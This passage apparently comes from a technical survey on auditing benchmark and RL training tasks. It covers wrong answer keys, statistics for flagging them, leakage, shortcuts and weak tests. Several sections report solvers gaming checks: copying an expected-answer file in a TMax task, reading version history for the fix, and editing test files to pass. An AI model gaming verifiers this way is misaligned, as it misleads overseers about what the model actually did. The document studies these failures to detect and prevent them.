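Some of the confirmed flaws are indisputable. One computer security question asks which of four options is not a classic security property, and the answer is marked as "Availability" when it should be "Correctness". In a chemistry question, a formula that belonged in the question was listed as the first answer option, which moved the real options down by one, so the wrong one is marked correct. An econometrics question begins "Consider an identical situation to that of question 21" but doesn't include question 21. Other flaws are a matter of the reviewer's judgement. In one ThaiExam question, a doctor hears the national anthem while running to an emergency, and the answer marked correct is to take the route where nobody will see the doctor skip it. The reviewer thought the doctor should take the fastest route.

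Precision on GSM8K rose as Truong and colleagues used more models, larger and newer models, and models from more organisations. They therefore recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and also suggest updating the panel every quarter. The AIR-Bench and ThaiExam panels had fewer models than recommended, with 41 and 40.

### Fitting a curve to each item

A correlation compresses a task's whole pattern of results into one number. Item response models instead fit a curve that gives the chance of a pass at each level of ability. Land and Bikel use a version with four parameters:

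P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. The floor, c, is the pass rate of very weak models, which is often the rate from guessing. The ceiling, d, is the pass rate that models approach as their ability increases. A sound item should have a ceiling near 1, even if it is very hard. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models choose the keyed answer less often, and the ceiling is near 0.

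The table gives pass rates for a two-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5. Ability is measured in standard deviations from the panel's average.

| Ability | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 51% | 49% |
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 1% |

Weak models look almost the same under both curves, so the evidence comes from the strong ones.

Land and Bikel fitted these curves to the answers of all 114 models in their study. The seven benchmarks include mathematics and science questions as well as the response comparisons described earlier. They fitted the curves in two stages because items with wrong answer keys would distort the ability estimates. First, they estimated each model's ability using only the 16,300 items with an item-rest correlation above 0.2. Then they held those abilities fixed and fitted each of 19,164 items separately.

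They fitted every item twice, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, which gives a falling curve. They then ranked the items by the second log-likelihood minus the first, highest first. A positive difference means that the falling curve explains the results better. They didn't rank by the fitted ceiling because most ceilings came out almost exactly 0 or 1, too similar to rank the items well. The fitting procedure also sometimes settled on a poor solution. For example, one item with a wrong key got a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fitted its results better.

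The comparison gave a positive difference for 874 items. One of the highest-ranked items is a request for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, whose code reads like a play. The response marked as better in the key contains code in Brainfuck, a language made up of single punctuation marks, while the rejected response uses the right language. A model has to recognise both languages to see that the key is wrong, which could explain why stronger models disagree with it more often.

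The table compares the ranking's precision with that of simpler rankings of the same data. The first two columns count only wrong answer keys as flaws and leave out items whose key is debatable. The last column also counts debatable keys as flaws.

| Ranking method | Top 100 | Top 200 | Top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0 against ceiling of 1 | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Lowest item-rest correlation | 98% | 88% | 67% |
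| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 89% | 92% | 79% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 80% | 74% | 66% |

The main result is 95% precision in the top 200, with debatable items excluded. Auditors can't remove those items in advance, so they would meet more doubtful cases than 95% precision would lead them to expect. In the top 100, the item-rest correlation does as well as the curve-fitting method and needs only a few lines in a spreadsheet. Curve fitting becomes worthwhile further down the list.

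Land and Bikel found that 81% of the 874 flagged items had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Since there were about 20 times as many unflagged items, flagging caught about 710 flawed items and missed about 550. Recall was therefore only a little over half, even with 114 models.

The flagged items are also concentrated in one benchmark, RM-Bench, which supplied 596 of the 874. RM-Bench presents each prompt in several styles, so one wrong label can produce several flagged items. In its hardest set of chat items, 32% of the fitted items were flagged, compared with under 1% in the multiple-choice version of the MATH competition problems. High precision on this collection doesn't show how well the method would work on a benchmark with a few unrelated errors.

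The reference labels are the largest source of uncertainty because a model produced them. GPT-5.4 read the arguments of up to three strong models that agreed with each key and up to three that disagreed, then decided whether the key was right. GPT-5.4 was also in the panel. Refitting without it left the ranking almost unchanged, but that does not rule out a shared bias. The method flags items where strong models reject the key, and a strong model then decides whether those rejections were right. If strong models share a misconception, the flag and the label will both be wrong in the same way.

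Land and Bikel also read the items with the largest differences by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes defended an answer key they considered debatable. Their reading supports the ranking for the top items, but it did not produce a separate precision figure. A human review of a random sample of flagged and unflagged items would be much stronger evidence if the reviewers did not know which items were flagged.

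### How precision falls with a smaller panel

Land and Bikel repeated the analysis with smaller panels. They ordered the models by ability and kept every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth one, which preserved the range from weak to strong. The figures are precision in the top 100 for wrong answer keys.

| Models in the panel | Ceiling comparison | Disagreement among the strongest ten |
|---|---|---|
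| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With seven models, the simpler method works better than fitting curves. Since fewer than ten models are available, it counts how many of the seven give answers that don't match the key. It is also easier to explain to a benchmark's author, so there is little reason to fit curves with fewer than about 15 models.

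Even 71% is far above the share of flaws in the whole collection, about 7% if debatable keys count. But a typical small panel would probably do worse than this one. Land and Bikel's seven models were spread evenly across the full range of ability, while an auditor's seven may be recent models with similar scores. The ability estimates were also based on thousands of short items. An agent benchmark with 100 tasks gives a much rougher idea of which models are stronger, and none of these studies tested such a benchmark.

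### A newer statistic and an old rival

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compares a new statistic, the signed isotonic R², with dozens of older ones. Hardy and Domingue also worked on the Stanford study with Truong. For each pair of tasks, the new statistic uses isotonic regression to find the never-falling curve that best predicts results on one task from results on the other. R², the share of variation that the curve explains, gets a plus sign if the two tasks' results tend to rise together and a minus sign otherwise. A task's score is the average of these signed values over all the other tasks.

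As printed, the formula gives zero for two pass/fail tasks when models that pass one tend to fail the other, because the best-fitting non-decreasing curve is flat. Hardy and colleagues say that wrong answer keys produce negative values, so an implementation should fit a decreasing curve when the relationship between the tasks is negative.

The paper measures each statistic by its AUC, the probability that a random flawed question ranks above a random sound one. Chance gives 0.5.

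| Statistic | MMLU high school maths | GSM8K | MMLU, five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Mean ordinary correlation with other tasks | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Mean tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Scalability coefficient | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Steepness in a two-parameter curve | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

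The new statistic is clearly better than the item-rest and tetrachoric correlations on high school maths, about as good on GSM8K and slightly worse on the five MMLU subjects. Its advantage over the mean ordinary correlation is small everywhere because, with pass/fail results, the isotonic R² of two tasks is the square of their ordinary correlation. Squaring gives more weight to strong relationships but adds no information. The new statistic could offer more on tasks with partial credit, where a curve can fit relationships that a straight line can't.

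The labels may inflate the AUCs of all these statistics. They come from the earlier team and from Truong and colleagues, who used tetrachoric correlation to choose which questions to review. Some flawed questions that correlate normally with the rest probably went unreviewed and were counted as sound.

Hardy and colleagues also ran 20 trials per benchmark with 50 models and 200 questions chosen at random. No statistic was reliably the best. The signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, but at 12.7, about a dozen other statistics beat it in a typical trial. Computing time hardly matters when choosing among the statistics. The slowest, the tetrachoric correlations, took just over three minutes for GSM8K, and the new statistic and many others together took 22 seconds.

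An auditor can reasonably start with the mean ordinary correlation or the item-rest correlation and put the effort saved into reading more tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

All these methods assume the models can be ordered on a single scale of ability. Suppose a benchmark has 90 mathematics questions in English and ten reading questions in Thai, and the models that are best at mathematics happen to be poor at Thai. All ten Thai questions will correlate negatively with the total score, so an auditor will flag them even if they are sound. An auditor can avoid this by computing the rest score within each subject, as Land and Bikel did when choosing items for their first stage.

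Their data suggest that a single scale approximates the benchmarks they used fairly well. When they hid a tenth of the answers, the fitted curves predicted them noticeably better than each item's average pass rate did. But when they estimated each model's ability separately on each group of items, the reward models were typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations from their own average, higher on the benchmarks that compare responses and lower on factual questions. Those gaps are large enough to mislead an auditor whose panel is mostly one kind of model.

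The methods also treat the models as independent once their ability is known, although related models share some mistakes. By the standard formula for averages, if the models' errors on a task correlate at only 0.1, 80 models provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. Land and Bikel excluded near copies only when their results correlated at 0.8 or more, which leaves plenty of overlap. At a minimum, an auditor should keep only one version of each model.

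The most troublesome assumption is that stronger models are more likely to be right. The GPQA Diamond questions in Land and Bikel's data give an idea of how it fails. An expert wrote each question, and two other experts had to answer it correctly before it entered the set. Land and Bikel couldn't judge such specialised questions themselves, so they treated every answer key as correct. Their method still flagged six of the 165 questions, one of which ranked in the top 200.

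The top-ranked of the six is a question about what a researcher should do before simulating how an invented molecule, which can take many forms, binds to a target. The key's answer is to combine computer predictions with early laboratory tests. Many strong models instead favour analysing all the forms and prioritising those most likely to be active. Across all 114 models in the panel, the observed answers are about five million times more probable under the falling curve than under the rising one. This is very strong evidence for the falling curve, but it doesn't show that the key is wrong.

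Land and Bikel think that on these six questions the weaker models answered almost at random while the stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong answer, as with the question about the hottest planet. This is likely true of some of them. But the six count as false alarms only because Land and Bikel assumed the keys were right, and no expert re-examined them. GPQA has at least one flawed question, the one with two identical options that Hu and colleagues found. One of the six asks which genomics mistakes are "the most common sources" of errors that are hard to spot. The strong models add one more mistake to the key's list, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs there. So at most six of the flagged questions are false alarms, and some of those six may be flawed.

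A subject expert can settle such cases, but further analysis of the same models' passes and failures cannot. Passes from stronger models may also settle them, so an auditor can rerun the ranking as new models appear to check for such passes.

### Publishing results for each task

Few auditors can afford to run 60 models, so these methods depend on other people's results. The auditor needs to know which models passed which tasks, and an average score doesn't show this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers and researchers should publish these per-task results whenever they report a benchmark score. Every evaluation already produces them, but most teams discard them after computing the average.

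To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record includes the original item, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and its score. Each dataset has responses from between 11 and 252 models, so some still have too few models for the statistics in this section.

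A smaller release can also be enough for ranking. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page has a table that marks answers as correct or incorrect for 180 models and 21,905 items, although not every model answered every item. Anyone can use it to recompute the correlations and challenge the list of suspicious questions. To find out why a question is suspicious, a reviewer usually needs the responses too, because a table of passes and failures can't show that a grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Regrading old attempts after repairing a verifier also requires the responses.

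The main objection is contamination, since public items and correct responses can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. The position paper argues that this risk and the extra work are manageable compared with the harm of relying on benchmarks that nobody can check. If a benchmark's items must stay private, its owner could publish the table of passes and failures under anonymous task numbers. Outsiders could then rank the tasks and report the most suspicious ones to the owner, who alone could read them and decide whether they are flawed.

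## Tasks that are passed for the wrong reason

A wrongly failed solution usually leaves evidence: the verifier prints an error message, the solver's developer has a reason to complain, and the task appears among the failures that auditors read first. A pass for the wrong reason looks the same as a legitimate pass, so few people investigate it, and in training the solver is rewarded for it. If every solver passes a task, the results show no reversal, and auditors can't compute a correlation.

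OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro suggests that false passes are hard to spot, even for people looking for them. Engineers and a pipeline of AI agents reviewed the same 286 flagged tasks, and OpenAI reports that they disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the whole benchmark), and the agents in about 30 (4.1%). Neither figure includes weak tests in the 445 tasks that the first filter did not flag.

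A pass can mislead an auditor when the solver learned the answer in training or found it in the environment, or when the tests accept incomplete work. An auditor can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. A solver that relies on memory should do worse on a fresh version of the task. One that relies on leaked files or web pages should do worse after the auditor removes the files and cuts off the network. The auditor can check for weak tests without a new attempt by regrading the saved solution with stronger tests.

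### Hiding the question

If a solver passes without something the task is supposed to require, the pass doesn't show the intended ability. The empty attempt in the control runs is an extreme case because it leaves out all the work. For multiple-choice questions, an auditor can test for this by hiding the question and showing only the options.

Suppose a solver sees only the answer options for 100 four-option questions and picks the right answer 45 times. Guessing would give 25 on average. The standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or 4.33 percentage points, so 45% is 20/4.33 = 4.6 standard errors above chance. A guesser would score at least this high about once in 90,000 tries. With only 20 questions, 45% would be 2.1 standard errors above chance, and a guesser would score at least that high about 4% of the time.

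This result rules out blind guessing. Either the options contain clues or the solver has memorized the questions, but the score can't show which explanation is right or which questions are affected. If the solver gets a share *s* of the questions right from clues or memory and guesses the rest, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/4 = 0.45, so *s* is about 27%. That means about 18 of the 45 correct answers are lucky guesses, and an auditor who flagged all 45 questions would be wrong about those. Repeating the test with models from several families helps identify the questions that solvers consistently answer correctly without seeing them.

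The 25% baseline assumes that correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. If the third option is correct 40% of the time, a solver that always picks it scores 40% without reading the questions. Shuffling the options before each run removes this clue.

Even a real clue in the options may be harmless. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A solver might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might instead infer from the options that the question is probably about recycling and answer correctly on that basis, which takes some of the knowledge the question is meant to test.

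To separate these cases, BenchMarker had three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model compared each guess with the real question, and BenchMarker counted a shortcut only if the two didn't match. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this reduced the apparent share of shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Counting every success without the question can therefore greatly overstate the number of shortcuts. But a model that had memorised TruthfulQA could also reconstruct the question from its options, and this method would count that item as harmless, so the share of items passed for the wrong reason may be higher than 6%.

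### Hiding images and files

The same test works for questions about images. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many subjects, Gemini-3-Flash scored 45.15% with the images and 20.43% without them. GPT-5-Mini fell from 21.32% to 9.75%. Most of the models' success therefore depends on the images, although some questions can be answered from the text alone.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller drops elsewhere. Four frontier models took six image and video benchmarks without the visual material and kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. The range across individual benchmarks was 60% to 99%. The models often described the missing images in detail and reasoned from those descriptions, so reading their explanations would not have revealed the problem.

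These percentages overstate the leak somewhat, because the paper divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them and does not subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 70% on yes/no questions with images and 55% without. Without images, it keeps 79% of its accuracy but only a quarter of its 20-point margin over chance. On four-option questions, where chance is 25%, the same scores would mean it kept two thirds of its margin. An auditor should report both scores, the chance rate and the ratio.

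The wording of the prompt also matters. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored markedly lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt implied that it was there. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) usefully compares four conditions: the full task, the image with the options, the question with the options, and the options alone. But its prompts tell the model what is missing, which may make the leak look smaller. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark paper, removes the image and leaves the prompt unchanged. Running both kinds of prompt takes little extra effort, and the higher score is the safer estimate of how much a solver can do without the image.

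For an agent task, the auditor can withhold a file that the solver needs, such as the data it has to analyse. Guessing rarely produces a precise figure or a working program, so even one pass suggests that the solver got the information elsewhere. The auditor then has to check where. The solver may have downloaded the same public dataset, which is leakage only if the task was meant to prevent that.

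### Passes that come too easily

A task that experts consider hard should separate strong solvers from weak ones. Suppose a weak solver usually passes 10% of attempts at a certain kind of task, but passes eight out of ten at one of them, about as many as the strongest solver. If its true pass rate on that task were 10%, the chance of this would be less than one in a million. The task is clearly easier for the weak solver than it looks, but that could be because it was leaked, has a shortcut or is just easy. A good next step is to withhold the question or a needed file and see whether the solver still passes.

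Asadi and colleagues showed that a weak solver can do well on questions about images without seeing them. They trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions.

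The text of the questions must therefore contain enough clues for a very high score, so a high score on ReXVQA is not good evidence that a model can read an X-ray. The frontier models may not have relied on those clues, since they presumably did not have the small model's special training on this benchmark.

When a passing run is unusually short, the auditor can find the first step where a key part of the answer, such as a number or function name, appears, and then check the earlier steps for its source. If the solver had just opened a file that contains the answer, the environment leaks it. If the answer appears before the solver has read anything relevant, it may have come from memory, although a good solver can sometimes solve a simple task immediately.

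### Changing names and values

Memorised answers often fail when a task's details change. If the auditor changes 30 reports to 20 in GSM8K's stapling question, the correct answer falls from 1,800 to 1,200. A solver that still answers 1,800 is probably repeating an answer it has seen. In a programming task, the auditor can rename a function in the instruction, the environment, the reference solution and the tests, then check that the reference solution still passes.

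Comparing the two versions task by task works best. Suppose a solver passes 80 of 100 original tasks and 60 of the changed ones. If it passes 25 tasks only in the original version and 5 only in the changed version, the difference is (25 − 5)/√30, or 3.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The pass rate may also fall for reasons other than memory. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, or the edited instruction may be less clear. Balepur and colleagues cite several studies in which models became unreliable after changes to a question's symbols, logic or language. The auditor can control for this by making the same kinds of changes to new tasks written after the solver's training data was collected. If the pass rate falls by 15 points on the new tasks and 20 on the old ones, memory may explain only about five points of the drop.

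A score that stays stable when a task's names and numbers are changed doesn't rule out leakage, because a solver that has memorised the method behind the solution can apply it to the new version.

### Passes that require unstated information

When a verifier checks for a detail that the instruction omits, a pass is more suspicious the harder that detail is to guess. For example, pylint-4551 requires a function named `get_annotation`, and some solvers will choose that name without being told because it describes what the function does. An exact and unusual error message would be much harder to guess.

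GPT-5.2's pass on django-14725, despite the unstated parameter, was one of the signs that led OpenAI to look for leaked tasks more systematically. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, instruction, reference solution and tests, and could try different approaches over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model recorded how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed. Because GPT-5 might have given the solutions away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI's staff then read the strong examples that they published.

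All three models could reproduce the reference solution or specific details of the instruction word for word on some tasks. The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest exposure in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced a short fix to the Django web toolkit after seeing part of the instruction that described what the code should stop doing. A good programmer could have worked out much of that fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment from the Astropy astronomy library word for word, which is harder to explain without exposure in training. Gemini 3 Flash produced the changed code with the correct line numbers from only a task's ID.

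This is strong evidence that some tasks leaked, but OpenAI did not report how many. It also says that models are more likely to pass tasks they have seen, but it published no comparison of pass rates on remembered and unremembered tasks. A model that can recite a fix when prompted doesn't necessarily use that memory when solving the task. A model that fails to recite the fix may still have memorized it, since a different prompt might have worked.

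Leakage was likely because the tasks come from popular open-source projects that model developers use as training data. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference solution word for word.

### Agreement with wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys can also reveal leakage. A capable solver's answers should usually differ from a wrong key, so a solver that repeatedly matches wrong keys may have learned them.

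Land and Bikel noticed this pattern in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, one of the six reward models in their panel. On benchmarks where the task is to pick the better response, its choices matched 78% of the answer keys that their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Every item has at least two options, so guessing would match at most about half of these keys, and poor ability alone can't explain the 78%.

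Land and Bikel offer two main explanations. One is accidental contamination, since the model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. The other is that the developers tuned the model too closely to public benchmarks, for example by using them to guide how they created training data or to choose between versions of the model. The model may also have picked up the same habits as the people or programs that labelled the benchmarks, such as preferring a short answer even when it is less helpful. It would then agree with their mistakes without having seen them.

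On factual multiple-choice questions, none of the reward models matched wrong answer keys unusually often. This makes a general tendency to copy wrong keys less likely, but it is consistent with all three explanations for the Skywork model's result. Skywork's training data is not public, so outsiders can't check it for overlap. Land and Bikel therefore call the result a screening signal, not proof. Some of the flagged keys may also be right, and matching those would not be suspicious.

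When an auditor corrects a wrong answer key, the old answer is worth recording. If a later model gives that answer much more often than similar models do, its developer should check the training data.

### How much leakage and shortcuts affect scores

Leaked tasks should be easier than others, but the measured difference can be small. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and treated a question as contaminated if it appeared online in the same or nearly the same form. By this measure, 47% of TruthfulQA was contaminated. They compared ten models' accuracy on contaminated questions and on the rest. The table gives averages across the 12 benchmarks and the result for shortcuts.

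| Possible flaw | Accuracy on questions with the flaw | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question appears online | 78% | 76% |
| Shortcut in the options | 73% | 77% |

The paper concludes that contamination tends to raise accuracy, but the average difference is only two points, and the models were more accurate on contaminated questions in only four of the 12 benchmarks. The effect was clearest on MMLU, where the models scored 85% on contaminated questions and 75% on the others. A second analysis, which accounted for differences in the models' abilities, also found that contaminated questions were easier overall.

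The search probably missed many leaked questions. In a hand-labelled sample, 86% of the questions it flagged were online, but the reported figures imply that it found only about 56% of the sample's online questions. The missed questions were counted as clean, which would make the two groups look more alike. Finding a question online also doesn't prove that a particular model saw it in training. And the comparison can't isolate the effect of leakage, because questions that people copy onto study websites may be easier to begin with.

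The shortcut result is more surprising, because a shortcut should help. The team's definition of a shortcut may explain it. Accuracy was much higher on the full set of questions that models could answer from the options alone than on the rest. The gap disappeared once the team excluded questions that the models had correctly inferred from the options. The remaining questions may include many vague or oddly worded ones, which would be hard both to infer from their options and to answer. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect every question with a shortcut to have a high pass rate.

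Removing questions that were contaminated or had shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models. This is reassuring for comparisons between large models trained on much of the same public text, but it is little evidence about how a model would rank if it had seen a benchmark its competitors hadn't.

### Tests that check too little

Careful review can miss weak tests. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its developers also had an AI agent try to cheat on every task. An independent auditor later gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. It gave 14 tasks a 3 and one a 2. The auditor read those 15, decided two ratings were mistaken, and lacked the expertise to judge three more. The other ten, or 11% of the benchmark's 89 tasks, had real problems.

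In the task with the lowest rating, the environment already contained material that gave away the finished result, and the tests checked only the result, so a solver could pass without doing the work described in the instruction. In another task, the reference solution broke one of the instruction's rules about which internet addresses to accept. No test covered that rule, so the reference solution passed and the control runs looked normal.

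The model did well as a filter, since ten of the 12 ratings that the auditor could judge were right. But the audit did not measure recall for the tasks that the model rated 4 or 5. It also identifies tasks that a bad solution could pass, but counting the bad solutions that did pass requires examining solvers' actual attempts.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, did this automatically for 1,136 passing attempts at 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their program labels each step of an attempt as exploring the code, changing it, checking the result or general planning, then scores the attempt's quality by comparing it with other passing attempts at the same task. The score falls if the solver repeats failed actions, skips steps that other solvers took or works in an unusual order. The program gave low scores to 122 passes (10.7%), which the paper calls lucky passes.

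| Type of low-quality pass | Passes | Cause suggested in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | Lack of planning |
| Partial fix | 41 | Gaps in the tests |
| Short attempt with no checking | 19 | Overconfident solver |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 | More than one good solution |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 | Solver didn't know when to stop |

The 41 partial fixes, 3.6% of all passes, matter most to someone auditing tasks. Most of the others suggest poor work habits, not a faulty verifier, and the 15 unusual but valid solutions are probably false alarms. Even the 41 are only candidates, because the program classified them from signals such as how much of the usual code change the solver made, and a smaller change may still be complete.

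The method can also miss false passes. It learns what good work looks like from other attempts that passed the same tests, so if most solvers exploit the same gap, exploiting it will look normal. The choice of solvers matters too, since only 0.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes were low quality, compared with 23.2% of GPT-4.1's.

Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63.1% of the 122 low-quality passes. If each task had the same number of passing attempts and the low-quality passes were scattered at random, the top ten tasks would still contain about 40% of them. The actual share is well above that, so features of the tasks probably play a part, although a hard task could lead to clumsy solutions even if its tests are sound. An auditor can start with those ten tasks, take each partial fix, write a test for whatever part of the instruction it seems to leave out, and regrade the saved solution. If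 that solution fails the new test and the reference solution passes it, the original tests were too weak.

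## Filtering training tasks by pass rate

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks that a program, called the verifier, can grade. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, often eight, and the verifier gives each pass a reward of 1 and each fail a 0. The model doesn't see the reference solution, so it learns from a task only through differences between the rewards for its own attempts.

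### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Many training methods turn each reward into an advantage. A positive advantage makes the steps in an attempt more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger number means a stronger push:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.33. The passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33 = 2.65, and each failing attempt gets −0.125/0.33 = −0.38.

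| Passes in a group of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Trainers therefore drop such tasks to save computing time. Some do this before training, while others discard groups of attempts that all pass or all fail as they come up during training, as in DAPO, a method Gupta and Joshi describe.

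Filtering by pass rate selects tasks that are useful to one model at one point in its training, but it doesn't test whether the tasks are valid. It drops sound tasks that are too hard for the model, along with broken tasks whose verifiers reject every answer, and it keeps any flawed task with an intermediate pass rate.

### Flawed tasks that pass the filter

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang et al., 2026) describes an example from TMax, a collection of synthetic command-line tasks. The solver has to recover the text of a scrolling news ticker from a video, but the environment contains a readable file with the expected text. In one attempt, the solver's own reconstruction scored 0.368 for similarity, below the required 0.85. The solver then copied the text from the file and passed.

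If the other seven attempts in the group are legitimate and fail, the copied answer gets an advantage of 2.65, so training pushes the model hard towards looking for answer files. Some methods don't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage to 0.875, but this is still more than the 0.5 that a pass gets in a group where half the attempts pass.

A false failure can do similar harm by penalizing a correct solution. Another TMax task asks for a Rust program that keeps only the letters a to z and spaces. One solver used `is_ascii_alphabetic` and produced the right output, but failed because a test searched the source code for `is_alphabetic`. If the other seven attempts had used the expected function, this valid solution would have received −2.65.

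Filtering by pass rate can even increase the share of flawed tasks. Suppose a set of 1,000 candidate tasks contains:

- 100 broken tasks that no attempt can pass
- 50 tasks that the solver passes only through a shortcut, which it finds in a quarter of its attempts
- 150 sound tasks that the solver passes honestly a quarter of the time
- 700 sound tasks that it always passes or never passes

The trainer makes four attempts at each task and keeps those with one, two or three passes. A task with a 25% pass rate has a 68% chance of being kept, whether its passes are genuine or false. The filter therefore keeps about 34 tasks with shortcuts and 102 sound ones. It removes all 100 broken tasks, but the share of flawed tasks rises from 15% to 25%, and all the remaining flaws produce false passes.

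### Two filtering pipelines

The table shows how two teams combined validity checks with pass-rate filters. LEGO-RL is a system for training coding agents, and RIVER-TMax is a filtered version of TMax.

| Stage | LEGO-RL | RIVER-TMax |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 36,884 | 14,399 |
| First filter | Rules for basic validity, variety of projects and complexity: 22,806 left | GPT-5.4 reads each task without running it: about 5,150 left |
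| Second filter | Build the environment and check the verifier: 21,681 left | GPT-5.4 attempts each task twice and must pass at least once: about 3,500 left |
| Third filter | Qwen3.6-27B attempts each task four times and must pass one to three times: 2,699 left | None |

In LEGO-RL, validity depends mostly on the second filter. Du and colleagues found that about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected had a verifier that applied the reference solution, so the reward didn't depend on what the solver had done. They also found shortcuts that checking the verifier alone would not reveal. Solvers read the project's version history, which can contain the fix, with an incidence of 4.6% to 20.5%, and edited test files with an incidence of 2.4% to 19.4%. Both shortcuts can produce middling pass rates. The team now hides the history while the solver works, withholds the tests until grading and reverses any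 edits to test files.

To measure the effect of the third filter, Du and colleagues trained the same model on four pools of 951 tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. One pool covered the full range of one to three passes, two covered the lower and upper halves of that range, and the fourth was a random sample taken before the third filter. After the early part of training, the model averaged 67.1% with the full range, 67.0% with the upper half and 64.0% with the lower half. With the random sample, it showed no net improvement by the end of training.

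Solvers never passed 72.7% of the tasks in the unscreened pool and always passed another 13.4%, so only about 14% were likely to teach the model anything. The experiment shows that a training set needs enough tasks of suitable difficulty, but not how many of the never-passed tasks were broken, because a task that solvers never pass gives an advantage of zero whether it is broken or just very hard. Each pool had only one training run, so the three-point gap between the two halves could be partly luck.

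Training on the full LEGO-RL set raised the model's score in the OpenHands scaffold from 64.0% to 70.4%, the best of 26 evaluations during the run. The last evaluation was 68.6%. The set was useful for training by either score, but a model can improve by training on a set that contains many flawed tasks.

RIVER-TMax puts more effort into validity. GPT-5.4 first reads the instruction, environment and verifier, and judges whether a competent solver could understand the task and pass by doing what it asks. It rated only 35.8% of the tasks clean and flagged the verifier as too weak in 40.4%. A second filter removes tasks that GPT-5.4 can't pass. Unlike LEGO-RL, it keeps tasks that the strong model always passes, because the models to be trained are much weaker. But this filter doesn't catch tasks with weak verifiers, since those are easy to pass.

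Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 120 of the tasks again without seeing the first verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but on only six of the 15 it had called clean. With so few clean tasks in the sample, the true rate of agreement on those tasks could be from about 16% to 68%. No human settled the disagreements, so the second model may have been too strict, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the tasks left after the first filter are sound.

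After supervised training, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 12.5% on four command-line benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on 3,500 random TMax tasks raised the average to 17.7%, and the complete RIVER method raised it to 19.4%. On one benchmark, the model trained on random tasks scored slightly higher than the RIVER model. Most of the improvement came without any filtering, although GPT-5.4 had found defects in nearly two thirds of the TMax collection. The extra 1.7 points can't be attributed only to removing invalid tasks, because RIVER also removed tasks that were too hard and penalised the model for repeating commands.

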